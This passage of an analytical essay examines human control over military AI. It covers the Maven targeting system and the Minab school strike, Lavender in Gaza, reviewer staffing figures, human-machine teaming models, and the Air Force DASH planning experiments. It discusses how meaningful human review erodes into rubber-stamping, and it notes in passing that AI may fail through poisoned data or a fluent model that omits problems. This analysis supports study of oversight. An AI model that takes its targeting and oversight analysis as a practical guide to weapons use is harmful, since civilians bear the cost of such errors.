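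These accounts can all be true. Maven could have recommended a site because an old database listed it as military, and a person could then have approved it. It is not known whether the recommendation led anyone to skip a check they would otherwise have made. If it did, the software contributed to the deaths even though it only repeated a human mistake. If not, the school might have been hit even in a slower campaign. The Pentagon's inquiry could probably answer this, but it had not been published as of 26 November.

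Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir then made dozens of changes to the Maven system, according to an account of Bloomberg's reporting in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is civilian. Central Command also added more public information and tightened its rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike. But Maven still can't correct the official databases, and it can't flag a conflict with an analyst's finding that is in neither those databases nor its other sources.

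The strike most clearly failed the information condition, one of the four conditions for meaningful human control, because nobody had told the reviewers that the building was a school. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career over two decades and that in 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts, The Decoder reports. Training may therefore have been a problem as well.

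The reviewers had the power to intervene. Albergotti's experts said officers would have taken the site off the list if they had known what it was. The reviewers probably also had enough time, at least in principle, because the compound was a planned target and the note was seven years old. How long anyone spent on the site in the final review is unknown.

The software may well have been predictable. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems in the war largely did what their makers programmed them to do. Even a reliable program will produce a false result from a false entry, so testing it without the data it uses in wartime would not have revealed the danger.

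Accountability has so far been poor. Admiral Cooper testified that the deaths at Minab "correlated" with a US attack, but the military has not formally accepted responsibility. President Trump said, "I don't think it was us". After a US drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility and explain what had happened. Almost nine months after Minab, it had published nothing comparable.

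### Lavender in Gaza

In Minab, people failed to discover that an entry was false. Reports from Gaza describe people who knew that a system made mistakes and approved its output anyway. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported on Lavender, an AI system that marked people as suspected members of Hamas and other armed groups. According to Keating's summary of the report, soldiers often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender's choices early in the war, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10 percent of the time. Some of the magazine's sources said they spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly checking that the target was a man.

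The Israeli military rejected this. It said it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict who is one, and that its information systems are merely tools for analysts. It also said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would be lawful.

The magazine relied on anonymous sources, and outsiders can't check what they said. But Israel's reply mostly describes what analysts are supposed to do, whereas the sources described what they did. An army can have a strict rule and still break it under pressure. One way to find out would be to look at how often reviewers rejected the system's targets. If a system marks 1,000 people, 100 of whom are not fighters, and reviewers reject only ten, they have approved at least 90 people who are not fighters. Checking that the target is a man will catch women the system marked by mistake and hardly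 anyone else.

### How many reviewers it takes

The first day of the Iran war brought more than 1,000 strikes. Nobody has published how long people spent reviewing each target, so the following figures are illustrative. If each of 1,000 targets took one person 20 minutes to review, the reviews would take about 333 hours in total. Finishing them in 24 hours would require about 14 people on duty at all times, or 42 reviewers working eight-hour shifts.

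When fewer people review targets, each target gets less time. If a second person must also check each target, each check gets half the time unless the headquarters doubles the number of reviewers.

| Reviewers on duty round the clock | Minutes per target, one check | Minutes for each check, two checks |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 40 | 20 |
| 14 | 20 | 10 |
| 7 | 10 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

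These numbers are for reviewers who never rest during a shift and targets that arrive at a steady rate. If all 1,000 targets arrived within six hours, reviewing each for 20 minutes would take 56 people. At 20 seconds per target, the pace that *+972*'s sources described, one person could get through the whole list in less than six hours.

Forty-two people is a small number for a large armed force. The targeting cell of 2003 had 2,000 people, and a cell of about 20 using Maven matched its output in exercises. If those 20 people split 1,000 targets among themselves and did nothing but review them for an eight-hour shift, each target would get less than ten minutes of one person's time. A force that cuts its targeting staff by 99 percent can lose its capacity to review targets just as the number of targets grows. It could keep that capacity by retaining a few dozen of the posts it would otherwise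 cut, if it can find people with the skills.

More review time helps only if reviewers can see new information. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 targets are mistakes and each check catches half of the remaining mistakes. One check leaves ten, and a second, independent check leaves five. But if both reviewers read the same outdated database, the second will probably miss whatever the first missed. This seems to have happened in Minab, where several reviews left the entry unchanged. The second reviewer would do better to start from recent pictures and public sources, without seeing the first reviewer's answer.

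Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI can speed up this kind of error if it simply copies what the military already does. Lewis also wants the military to check the results after each strike, because otherwise it can't know whether its tools are making things better or worse.

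### The argument from speed

Some people would object that even a well-staffed review is too slow. They would argue that machines decide faster than people and the side that decides faster wins, so human review must go because it takes time that could settle the outcome. Few officials say this openly, and Albergotti found no sign that the US military or Palantir wants to remove people altogether. But the same reasoning can lead militaries to cut a review to a few seconds while a person still formally approves each strike.

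The first premise is true of many tasks, such as searching pictures and matching weapons to targets, which software does far faster than a staff can. But deciding whether to attack also involves checking whether the information is correct. Software can read a seven-year-old entry in one second, but the entry may be out of date. Software speeds up the checking only if someone has connected it to the right evidence and set it to check.

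The Iran war shows that a side can be much faster and still not win, contrary to a long-held view in military thought. John Boyd, a US Air Force officer, described fighting as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and many officers concluded that whoever completes the cycle faster will win. In the Iran war, Cooper had reportedly told Washington by July that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet in late November Iran was still attacking US forces and oil tankers. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". One war can't show that speed is useless, though, and a slower campaign might have gone worse.

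Whether the delay from a review matters depends on the target. If a headquarters has enough reviewers, a 20-minute review delays each strike by 20 minutes but does not reduce the number of strikes per day. A strike on a building can be reviewed the day before. A mobile missile launcher may drive away during a 20-minute review, and an incoming missile leaves no time for one.

Even then, people can still exercise judgement without reviewing each shot. A commander can decide beforehand what a ship's defences may fire at, where and for how long, and an operator can watch the defences and stop them. Haste is also dangerous in air defence. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed overwhelmed sailors.

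The conclusion also assumes that saving time matters more than avoiding the mistakes a review would have caught. That is hard to believe for the compound in Minab, which had probably been on a target list for years and could not move. A proper review there would have taken an analyst a few hours.

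## Whether the machine is a tool, a teammate or something like a working dog

How well people can control a machine depends partly on how they work with it, and armed forces increasingly describe this work as teamwork. The US military wants intelligent machines to be "trusted partners" to their operators as well as tools, according to *Trusted Partners*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Atlantic Council's *How modern militaries are leveraging AI* (2023) warns that forces without "human-machine teaming" risk losing their advantage to forces that use it. Hepworth and colleagues describe machines changing from tools to teammates as they improve and soldiers get used to them. The choice of word influences how engineers design a machine, how far operators trust it and whom people blame when it fails.

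### What makes a team

In a human-machine team, people and machines do tasks that depend on each other, and they adjust to each other as they work. A designer can check for this dependence by going through a job step by step and asking who could do each step, who could help, and what each would need to see or change in the other's work. If neither needs anything from the other, they are working side by side rather than as a team.

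A team needs more than dependence. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004) lists four requirements based on how people work together. Team members agree to work together, often without saying so, and warn the others before they drop out. They can predict one another's actions, can redirect one another when conditions change, and maintain common ground, meaning the knowledge and assumptions they share.

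Common ground takes effort even among people. Researchers watched an Army exercise in which an important event appeared on a shared display that didn't show who had seen it. The brigade commander couldn't tell whether one of his staff had noticed the event, so he had to do an aide's job and call to check.

If ice makes one wing of an aircraft lose lift, the automation can silently compensate. The crew may learn of the problem only when the automation nears its limit, and then have to take over an unbalanced aircraft. An alarm could alert them sooner, but Klein and colleagues warn that alarms with fixed thresholds usually go off too early or too late.

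Many of their ten challenges concern this kind of communication. A machine has to show what it is doing and what it will do next, respond to signals from people, and take part in changing the goal. It has to draw attention to what matters without sending people too many messages. Some of these aims conflict. For example, a machine that adapts to its operator becomes harder for the operator to predict.

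In 2004 the researchers thought that no existing or foreseeable machine could fully take part in the kind of agreement that people make. Language models can now discuss a goal and revise a plan in ordinary English, which provides part of what was missing. But a model that discusses a plan fluently may still fail to report a problem with it.

### A target list, a drone and a chatbot

A ranked list of targets, such as the one Maven produces, fails most of these tests, so it is a tool used by a team of people. The analyst depends on the list, but the program does the same thing whether or not the analyst understands its output. The analyst can redirect the program only in a limited way, by sorting and filtering the results. The two share little common ground, because the program has no access to what a colleague told the analyst this morning, and the analyst may not know how old the program's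 data is.

A drone that flies beside a crewed aircraft, such as Australia's MQ-28A Ghost Bat, can come much closer to being a teammate. If it flies ahead to look for enemy radars, what it finds changes the pilot's route, which in turn changes where the drone has to fly. The pilot can redirect it by radio and, after enough flights, predict most of what it will do. When it runs low on fuel, it signals that it is leaving. The pilot and drone are then working as a team, at least while the radio works. If the enemy jams the link, the pilot can rely only on predictions, and common ground starts to erode. A drone that flies a fixed route and never responds to the pilot isn't a teammate, even if it flies beside the aircraft.

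The staff chatbot is harder to classify. An officer can redirect it easily, and a conversation builds some common ground because each answer can draw on what the officer has already typed. But an officer who asks one question about fuel stocks is using it as a tool to look something up. The chatbot is also hard to predict, because the same question can produce different answers and the Pentagon may change the model behind it. An AI agent would be more like a teammate if it updated a supply plan as the officer changed the route, warned when the trucks would run out of fuel, and accepted corrections, but most office use of chatbots is probably nothing like this.

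### Tool or teammate

Some researchers would drop the word "teammate" altogether. Ben Shneiderman, an American computer scientist, prefers to treat machines as tools. He argues that the word "teammate" hides who is responsible and invites misplaced trust. People in a team share the blame for a failure, but a machine cannot be tried in court for its part. Under the tool model, the operator must choose the right tool, know its limits, check its results and answer for them.

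Some researchers who want machines to be team players lend some support to the worry about trust. Klein and colleagues point out that people often predict what their teammates will do by imagining how they themselves would think, and that this usually fails with machines. An operator who thinks of a program as a colleague may assume that it would report anything odd about a target, as a human colleague would.

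Supporters of the teammate model mainly claim that joint work needs communication in both directions. They can hold this view without believing that a machine is a colleague in every respect. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) say designers must ensure from the start that users can see what the machine is doing and will do next, and can redirect it smoothly. Operators have more to do under this model, because they must keep the machine informed and watch for signs of trouble as well as do their own work. Coordination takes time and energy, so Klein and colleagues included limiting that effort among their ten challenges.

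Treating a machine as a tool or as a teammate can lead to much the same design. A good tool can also show its status, accept corrections and warn of ice, without operators having to think of it as a colleague. The two models still differ in what they lead operators to expect. For a target list, "tool" is the safer word because it reminds analysts that checking is their job. The word suits the drone less well, because an operator who expects it to do nothing until told will be unprepared when it changes course by itself.

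### The handler and the dog

*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) proposes the military dog as a model for machines that act with some independence and whose workings nobody can fully see. Dogs share both traits, and armies already work with them. On this model, the operator of an opaque AI system is its handler.

A handler can't see into a dog's mind but knows how the dog tends to behave. Wood imagines two Labradors told to fetch something. A hunting dog will race off with little regard for obstacles, whereas a guide dog will first make sure the blind person it serves is safe. Both will probably bring the object back, but the handler needs to know their training to predict how. Similarly, two AI systems that pass the same test may reach the goal in very different ways.

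Handlers get this knowledge from long experience, so Wood wants them to take part in training the AI system. They would learn what data it is trained on, watch it make mistakes, see how engineers correct them, and try to trick or break it. In the field, an officer could order a handler to use the system, but the handler would have to judge whether that was lawful and halt the strike if it wasn't. Afterwards, the handler would help technicians find faults and have a say in any retraining. The handler is responsible for what the system does, just as a dog handler is responsible for the decision to take off the muzzle.

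This puts familiarity ahead of explanation. A handler in combat may have no time to read why a system chose a target, but might still sense that something is wrong. Wood concedes in a footnote that familiarity doesn't automatically make behaviour predictable. Pet owners can often tell when something is wrong with their animals, but they aren't always good at predicting what the animals will do. Handlers therefore need some technical knowledge too.

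Intuition also needs feedback. A dog handler sees straight away whether the dog has bitten the wrong person, whereas an analyst who approves a strike on a distant building may never learn who was inside.

Wood admits that machines differ from dogs. A dog's mistake usually belongs to a particular situation and affects one place, but a machine's may point to a larger fault, and a fault in networked software can spread to many weapons. Dogs make mistakes out of fear or frenzy, while AI systems fail because of programming errors, electronic attack, or bad or poisoned data, so a handler has to look for different signs. Dogs can also show sincerity to their handlers, and it is unclear how a machine could.

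A bond like the one between handler and dog creates another difficulty, because armies use robots partly to avoid losing soldiers. Wood cites a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to rescue a robot. Wood suggests pairing the handler with a program that can move between vehicles, so that the handler can lose a vehicle without losing the partner.

Wood wants handlers to treat AI systems as partners, though he doesn't claim that today's systems are agents in the philosophical sense. His reason is that someone who thinks of an unpredictable system as a tool like a hammer will use it carelessly. He acknowledges that the comparison with dogs might also make people trust the system too much, since most people like dogs, but he leaves that risk to psychological research.

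The working-dog model also suits some jobs better than others. An armed force could train a few hundred drone operators alongside their machines, much as it trains dog handlers. It could hardly involve Maven's more than 100,000 users in training the software, and the Pentagon's push to keep its AI models current may replace a model before users learn how it behaves. If the force still held those users responsible as handlers, it would be blaming them without the familiarity that is supposed to justify the blame, which is close to the "moral crumple zone" that Bode describes.

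### Performance trust and moral trust

Wood distinguishes two kinds of trust that people can have in a machine, following Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who studied how ordinary people use words related to trust. Performance trust is confidence that someone or something is capable and reliable, while moral trust is confidence that they are sincere and ethical. People usually want both from other people but mostly want performance from machines.

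Performance trust and moral trust can conflict. Suppose one weapon reliably hits enemy vehicles regardless of who is nearby, while another holds back when civilians may be present and so completes fewer strikes. The first deserves more performance trust and the second more moral trust. A single score for "trustworthiness" would hide this difference. The mission also matters, because a drone built only to kill might suit an army fighting another army but not a peacekeeping force.

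Wood argues that even an opaque system could warrant most of this trust. Extensive tests could show that it is capable and reliable. If it always held back when targets were unclear or civilian deaths were likely, he thinks it would be reasonable, if slightly awkward, to call it ethical, and he doubts only that it could be sincere.

Senior officers also seem to want more than performance. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI for strategic decisions. The experiment varied nine of the AI's attributes, according to Brookings' *Trust but verify*. Trust here meant deciding to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. The officers trusted AI more when it was precise, served non-lethal purposes and left people some control. They also trusted it more when it was under international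 oversight, which doesn't directly make a program more accurate. They may have assumed that an overseen system would be better tested, or they may also have wanted some moral assurance.

### Centaurs and minotaurs

A person may not stay in charge permanently, whether they work with the machine as a teammate or as its handler. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, coined the term "centaur warfighting" for teams in which people direct machines, after the mythical half-human, half-horse. One of his examples is C-RAM, an American radar-controlled gun that shoots down rockets and mortar shells. It can fire by itself, but doctrine requires a person to authorise each engagement. Wood finds the image useful but objects that it hides how much the machine does alone, because it fuses the person and machine into one body.

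Sparrow and Henschke (2023) raise a different objection in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*. They expect machines to direct the people in many future teams, and compare such teams to the minotaur, which has a bull's head on a human body. Amazon's warehouses already work roughly like this. Software chooses which goods to ship and tells workers what to collect and where.

Sparrow and Henschke expect minotaurs to spread partly because AI is better at the mental work of war than robots are at the physical work. Software can identify targets and plan a ship's route, but people still have to load the weapons, service the engines and clear buildings. This gap is easy to miss because the best-known military robots fly, and the air has few obstacles. They made this argument in 2023, and better robots would weaken it by reducing the need for human bodies. But better robots may not put people back in command.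 Sparrow and Henschke suspect that software able to cope with mud and rubble would also be better at planning battles.

They then argue that machines can often choose targets well enough, because in some areas every enemy tank or submarine is a lawful target and AI can distinguish these from civilian vehicles. That is plausible at sea or in open desert, but much less so for buildings, whose appearance may reveal little about who is inside.

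An AI system that combines data from many sensors will often have a better view than any one soldier, and people tend to over-trust systems that are usually right. Ignoring the system's advice would come to seem reckless, and soldiers would gradually come to treat the advice as an order. Sparrow and Henschke suspect that C-RAM is already a minotaur, because its operator is unlikely to contradict it.

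Soldiers may not defer to the machine so readily. Lushenko notes that some are sceptical enough to keep intervening, and Resnick Samotin (2026) writes that evidence on how armed forces interact with AI remains limited. As with Lavender, approvals alone don't show whether the person or the machine is in control. If C-RAM is nearly always right, careful and careless operators will both approve nearly everything and differ only when it is wrong.

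Sparrow and Henschke also argue from speed, expecting forces that let machines decide to beat forces that wait for people. Here too, the argument is much weaker for attacks on fixed targets than for defence against incoming rockets.

Finally, they give moral reasons for using minotaurs. Machines could reduce friendly-fire deaths and the danger to soldiers, and an army fighting for a just cause has reason to be as strong as possible. These reasons all concern the army's own people or its chance of winning, and leave out civilians, who also matter in the ICRC's approach.

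Sparrow and Henschke take the moral objections seriously. One comes from the philosopher Immanuel Kant, who held that people must never treat others merely as means. A machine that sends soldiers to their deaths seems unable to show them the respect this requires. Another is that power over people is arbitrary when its holder can't give and answer reasons. Sparrow and Henschke reply to both that human generals also use soldiers for larger purposes, and that soldiers consent to this when they enlist. They still find it hard to dismiss the feeling that something would be wrong with a machine sending soldiers to their deaths.

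There may be more to this feeling than they allow. A bereaved family can ask a human commander for reasons, and a court can put the commander on trial. In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, a US Army War College podcast with Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke, Sparrow says that a computer can't explain to a grieving relative why a son has come home in a body bag. He also imagines a soldier at a checkpoint who is asked why he is there and replies, "A computer told me to be here", which would do little to win over an occupied population.

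Whether a team is a centaur or a minotaur also depends on where one draws its boundary. If an AI system led a squad and a human officer commanded the system, the soldiers would be part of a minotaur and the officer part of a centaur. A general could therefore truthfully say that people were in charge even if most soldiers took their orders from software. Sparrow and Henschke add that if machines must not give people orders, it is hard to see why they should be allowed to kill people. Opponents of minotaurs may therefore have to oppose autonomous weapons as well.

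### What cadets think of taking orders from a machine

Lushenko and Sparrow surveyed US military cadets, who may one day serve in such teams. In the podcast, Lushenko says they found that cadets can be trained to trust and support minotaur warfare about as much as they already trust AI used for strategic decisions. He says senior officers have learned to support technologies they don't trust, because military leaders regard AI as essential to staying ahead of an enemy.

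The cadets' answers are evidence that young officers wouldn't reject minotaurs outright, but weaker evidence of what they would do if a machine ordered them into a building under fire. Members of the armed forces may also show more trust in machines than they feel. Lushenko points out that leaders set the culture and that subordinates' use of new technology may reflect what others expect of them.

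Being familiar with computers doesn't necessarily make such trust wise. Sparrow argues in the same podcast that people who grew up with a technology may understand it better, or may have stopped noticing what is wrong with it. Henschke adds that how much people trust a machine is separate from how trustworthy it is. Training cadets to trust a minotaur would help if its orders were good, but it would also remove one of the few remaining checks on bad orders.

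## When a person and an AI together do better than either alone

A person who checks an AI system's output can correct its mistakes, but can also overrule it when it is right. Researchers call a person and an AI complementary when the two together outperform whichever of them is better alone. Suppose an analyst identifies 80 percent of vehicles correctly, a program identifies 95 percent, and the two together identify 90 percent. The program has helped the analyst, but the two are not complementary because the program alone would have been more accurate.

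### How much a check can add

Three numbers determine how often such a pair is right. The AI gives a right output with probability *a*. The person accepts right outputs with probability *p* and corrects wrong ones with probability *q*. The final answer is right if the AI was right and the person accepted its output, or if the AI was wrong and the person corrected it. The pair is therefore right with probability

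*ap* + (1 − *a*)*q*

The pair beats the AI alone only if this is greater than *a*, which means that

(1 − *a*)*q* > *a*(1 − *p*)

The left side is the share of answers the person fixes, and the right side is the share the person spoils. To be complementary, the pair must also beat the person working alone.

If a program labels 1,000 items and is right 88 percent of the time, it gets 120 wrong. A person who catches half of those mistakes fixes 60 labels. That person can overrule up to 60 of the 880 right labels, or about 7 percent, before the pair does worse than the program alone. If the program is right 98 percent of the time, it makes only 20 mistakes and the person fixes ten. The limit then drops to ten of the 980 right labels, or about 1 percent.

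The table assumes that the person always corrects half of the wrong outputs.

| AI alone is right | Most right outputs the person can overrule without making the pair worse than the AI | Pair is right if the person overrules 5 percent of right outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 33% | 77.0% |
| 88% | 6.8% | 89.6% |
| 95% | 2.6% | 92.8% |
| 98% | 1.0% | 94.1% |

The reviewer in the last column raises the weakest program's accuracy by 17 points and lowers the strongest program's by almost four. The pair's accuracy still rises as the program improves, but once the program is right 95 percent of the time, it is more accurate without this reviewer. Better AI therefore makes it harder for a human check to be useful. People also tend to stop looking for mistakes they rarely find, which would lower *q* and tighten the limit further.

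Checking fewer outputs can help. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 labels from the 98 percent program come from blurred pictures, and these include 15 of its 20 mistakes. If the reviewer who overrules 5 percent of correct labels checks only those 100, they fix seven or eight mistakes and introduce about four. Checking all 1,000 would fix ten and introduce 49. But this works only if someone can tell beforehand where the mistakes are likely to be. The outdated entry for the school in Minab may have looked no more doubtful than the entries around it.

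### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts every mistake equally. Suppose a program proposes 1,000 buildings as military targets, and 20 of them are civilian. A reviewer removes ten of the civilian buildings but also wrongly removes 30 military ones. Accuracy falls from 98 to 96 percent, even though the review has prevented ten strikes on civilian buildings. It has also prevented strikes on 30 military targets, some of which the force could attack later with better evidence.

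If a wrong strike is *c* times as bad as a wrongly rejected target, the check is worth having when *c*(1 − *a*)*q* > *a*(1 − *p*). With *c* = 10 and a program that is right 98 percent of the time, the reviewer could reject about 10 percent of the real targets and the check would still be worth having, compared with 1 percent if the two errors were equally bad. Human review can therefore be worthwhile even when the AI is very accurate and people are no better than it at recognising targets, but this depends on how bad a wrong strike is.

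The formula also requires answers that can be scored as right or wrong. A label such as "tank" can be scored this way, but a judgement that the expected civilian deaths would be excessive cannot. A label can also be right when the decision that follows from it is wrong. In October 2019, during the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) bases its account of Maven's role on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Barakat, a survivor who lost an arm, said two friends had been driving him home from work at an olive press. Both friends died. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm. If his account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was to treat it as hostile.

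Finally, *q* depends on what information the reviewer has that the program lacks. Suppose a person and an AI are each right 90 percent of the time. Both will be wrong in 1 percent of cases if their mistakes are independent, but in 10 percent if they make their mistakes in the same cases, and then the person's check adds nothing. Testing each separately would not reveal the difference. A shared source of error, the outdated database, seems to explain why repeated reviews missed the school in Minab.

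### What earlier experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, most of them outside the armed forces. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the pairs did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23, a small but statistically significant loss. When the AI was better than the people, the pair tended to do worse than the AI alone.

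In one experiment on recognising bird species, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the pair 90 percent. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the pair 69 percent. In general, pairs did better than either alone when the person was more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to follow the AI.

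Pairs tended to do worse than the better partner alone when they had to choose between set options, as an analyst does when labelling a target. They did better when they created something, such as a text. That might encourage staff officers who draft plans with AI, but only about a tenth of the results came from creation tasks, and the average gain was not statistically significant.

The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, so the average loss was measured with AI systems that are now obsolete. The pattern will probably outlast that average because it follows from the arithmetic. As AI overtakes people at more tasks, more people will be in the same position as those who judged hotel reviews.

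Maven was once worse at image recognition than the people using it. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that people in the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven managed about 60 percent, and less than 30 percent in snow. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports that the first generation of models, from around 2017, sometimes scored below 10 percent in unfamiliar terrain. None of these figures describes the current system. On the 2024 figures, a person and Maven together had to exceed 84 percent to do better than either alone. An analyst who accepted 95 percent of Maven's correct labels would have had to correct more than two-thirds of its wrong ones to reach that level. Even if the pair fell short, Maven could have been useful for searching more images than people had time to look at.

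### The US Air Force's planning experiments

Since 2025 the US Air Force has tested AI with battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation. It calls the experiments DASH, for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Software companies and a team of military coders spend about two weeks in Las Vegas building tools for one small part of the battle manager's job, and crews then try them in a simulated battle.

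In the first experiment in spring 2025, the tools suggested what a crew could do about something on the battlefield, such as attacking or resupplying it. Crews worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. *Air Force Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming* (Henley, 2025) reports that crews decided seven times faster on average with the tools, and that the tools produced three times as many valid solutions as people did, with about as many errors. Some of the gain may have come from practice, because the crews always did the unaided run first.

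The second experiment, in July 2025, was about choosing weapons for a target. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that people produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the AI produced ten in about eight seconds. The speed-up depends heavily on what one counts. The AI was about 120 times faster at producing a set of plans and about 400 times faster per plan, but Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, gave a figure of 16 times in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*.

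Some of the plans would have failed for easily overlooked reasons. For example, one proposed infrared-guided weapons in unsuitable weather, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. The official account, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that the software was about as accurate as people and that, in one case, one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent.

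Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. At ten seconds each, a person would need 50 minutes to read the options for a single problem. A battle manager will look at the first few, so how the software ranks its solutions matters much more than how many it produces.

The third experiment, in September 2025, produced the largest gap in quality. Crews from the United States, Canada and Britain had to plan whole courses of action, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship. Henley (2026) reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people working without AI took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The AI tools took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's plans met the same standard.

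Ohlund gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately chosen unfamiliar problems and put people under stress. Participants had to absorb about 20 pages of documents, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had reworked all the briefing material so that its software could read it. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. The comparison also sets the best tool against people in general, when it would be fairer to compare it with the best crew.

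The published results also don't include how many plans were valid when people worked with the best tool, the number that would show complementarity. If a person had caught half of that tool's bad plans, rejecting more than about 1.5 percent of its good ones would have made the results worse. The crews may have stayed under that limit, and they may also have improved plans in ways that a grade of valid or invalid does not capture. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation.

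This number matters more as the Air Force gives more of the work to software. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*, Ohlund describes a more advanced arrangement in which the computer makes, sorts and ranks all the recommendations and a person makes the final decisions. That person's job would be much like the reviewer's in the formula.

In May 2026 the Air Force linked three kinds of tool, so that one proposed what to do about a target, another chose the weapons and a third built the full plan. Captain Adam Sochia said his team could now do five or six tasks in the time one had taken a week earlier, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. The Air Force was still analysing its data when it released this account. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes developers sitting behind the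 crews and quickly changing the software in response to their comments. This helps improve a tool, but makes it hard to tell how much of the gain came from the software and how much from the crews' extra week of practice.

Linking tools also compounds their errors. If each of three tools is right 90 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, only 73 percent of final plans will be free of mistakes. A person who sees only the finished plan may not be able to tell which step went wrong.

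A July 2026 experiment also compared runs with and without the companies' tools. The official account, Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, says teaming people with AI can significantly speed up operations, but gives no figures.

The Air Force wants to adopt such tools, and it also wrote the scenarios, graded the plans and chose which results to publish. It is still hard to dispute that small teams built software in two weeks that could produce plans in seconds, many of them usable. The size of the benefit is much less certain, because the Air Force has little reason to publicise weaker results. A better test would give crews the same problems in random order under three conditions (people alone, AI alone and both together), have outsiders grade the plans without knowing who made them, and report every tool's score.

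Some Army units take a less favourable view of AI planning. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that a brigade that used AI in a realistic exercise at Fort Polk in April 2026 found it poor at developing courses of action, but useful for testing them and getting orders out faster. In an article from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, an Army staff describes using AI as a coach that made its work more rigorous, while the plans officer developed the courses of action at the map with the commander.

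These accounts are consistent with the Air Force's results. The second staff never asked the AI for courses of action, so its experience doesn't show that the AI would have done badly. The tasks were also different. A battle manager matching weapons to targets can work from tables of ranges and probabilities. A brigade has to decide where to concentrate its forces and how much risk to take, and a workable plan can still be a bad choice.

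### AI-aided strikes in Somalia

Planning experiments can't show what happens to civilians. Shabibi's study for Airwars, the group that counted the dead in Minab, compares US strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven's image recognition arrived there in December 2017 with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny reports that Airwars recorded 64 alleged US strikes before and 153 after, and that the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. About one strike in seven reportedly killed or injured civilians before Maven, and more than one in five did afterwards.

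Most of the increase in civilian deaths goes with the increase in strikes. At the earlier average of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 reflect a rise to 0.52 deaths per strike. The share of harmful strikes also rose, from one in seven (about nine of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), but with numbers this small, the difference could easily be chance.

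The rules for strikes changed at about the same time. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities", which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The looser rules therefore covered about nine months of the two years before Maven and all of the two years after. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. Either change could have raised both the number of strikes and the harm from each, even without AI.

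Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm, which is a fair answer to Palantir's claim that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. But the figures are equally weak evidence that Maven increased harm. A before-and-after count can't show whether Maven made individual strikes more accurate while the looser rules made them more dangerous, or whether it helped the military find more targets that the new rules allowed it to attack.

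It would be useful to compare these results with those from a country where the rules had loosened but Maven was not yet in use. The most direct test would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes in the same months that did not, but the military may not have the records to make this comparison. When Airwars asked US Central Command about a strike that had killed a civilian, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used AI to choose the target, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was one of 85 that an official had described as using AI.

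## Trust, reliance and automation bias

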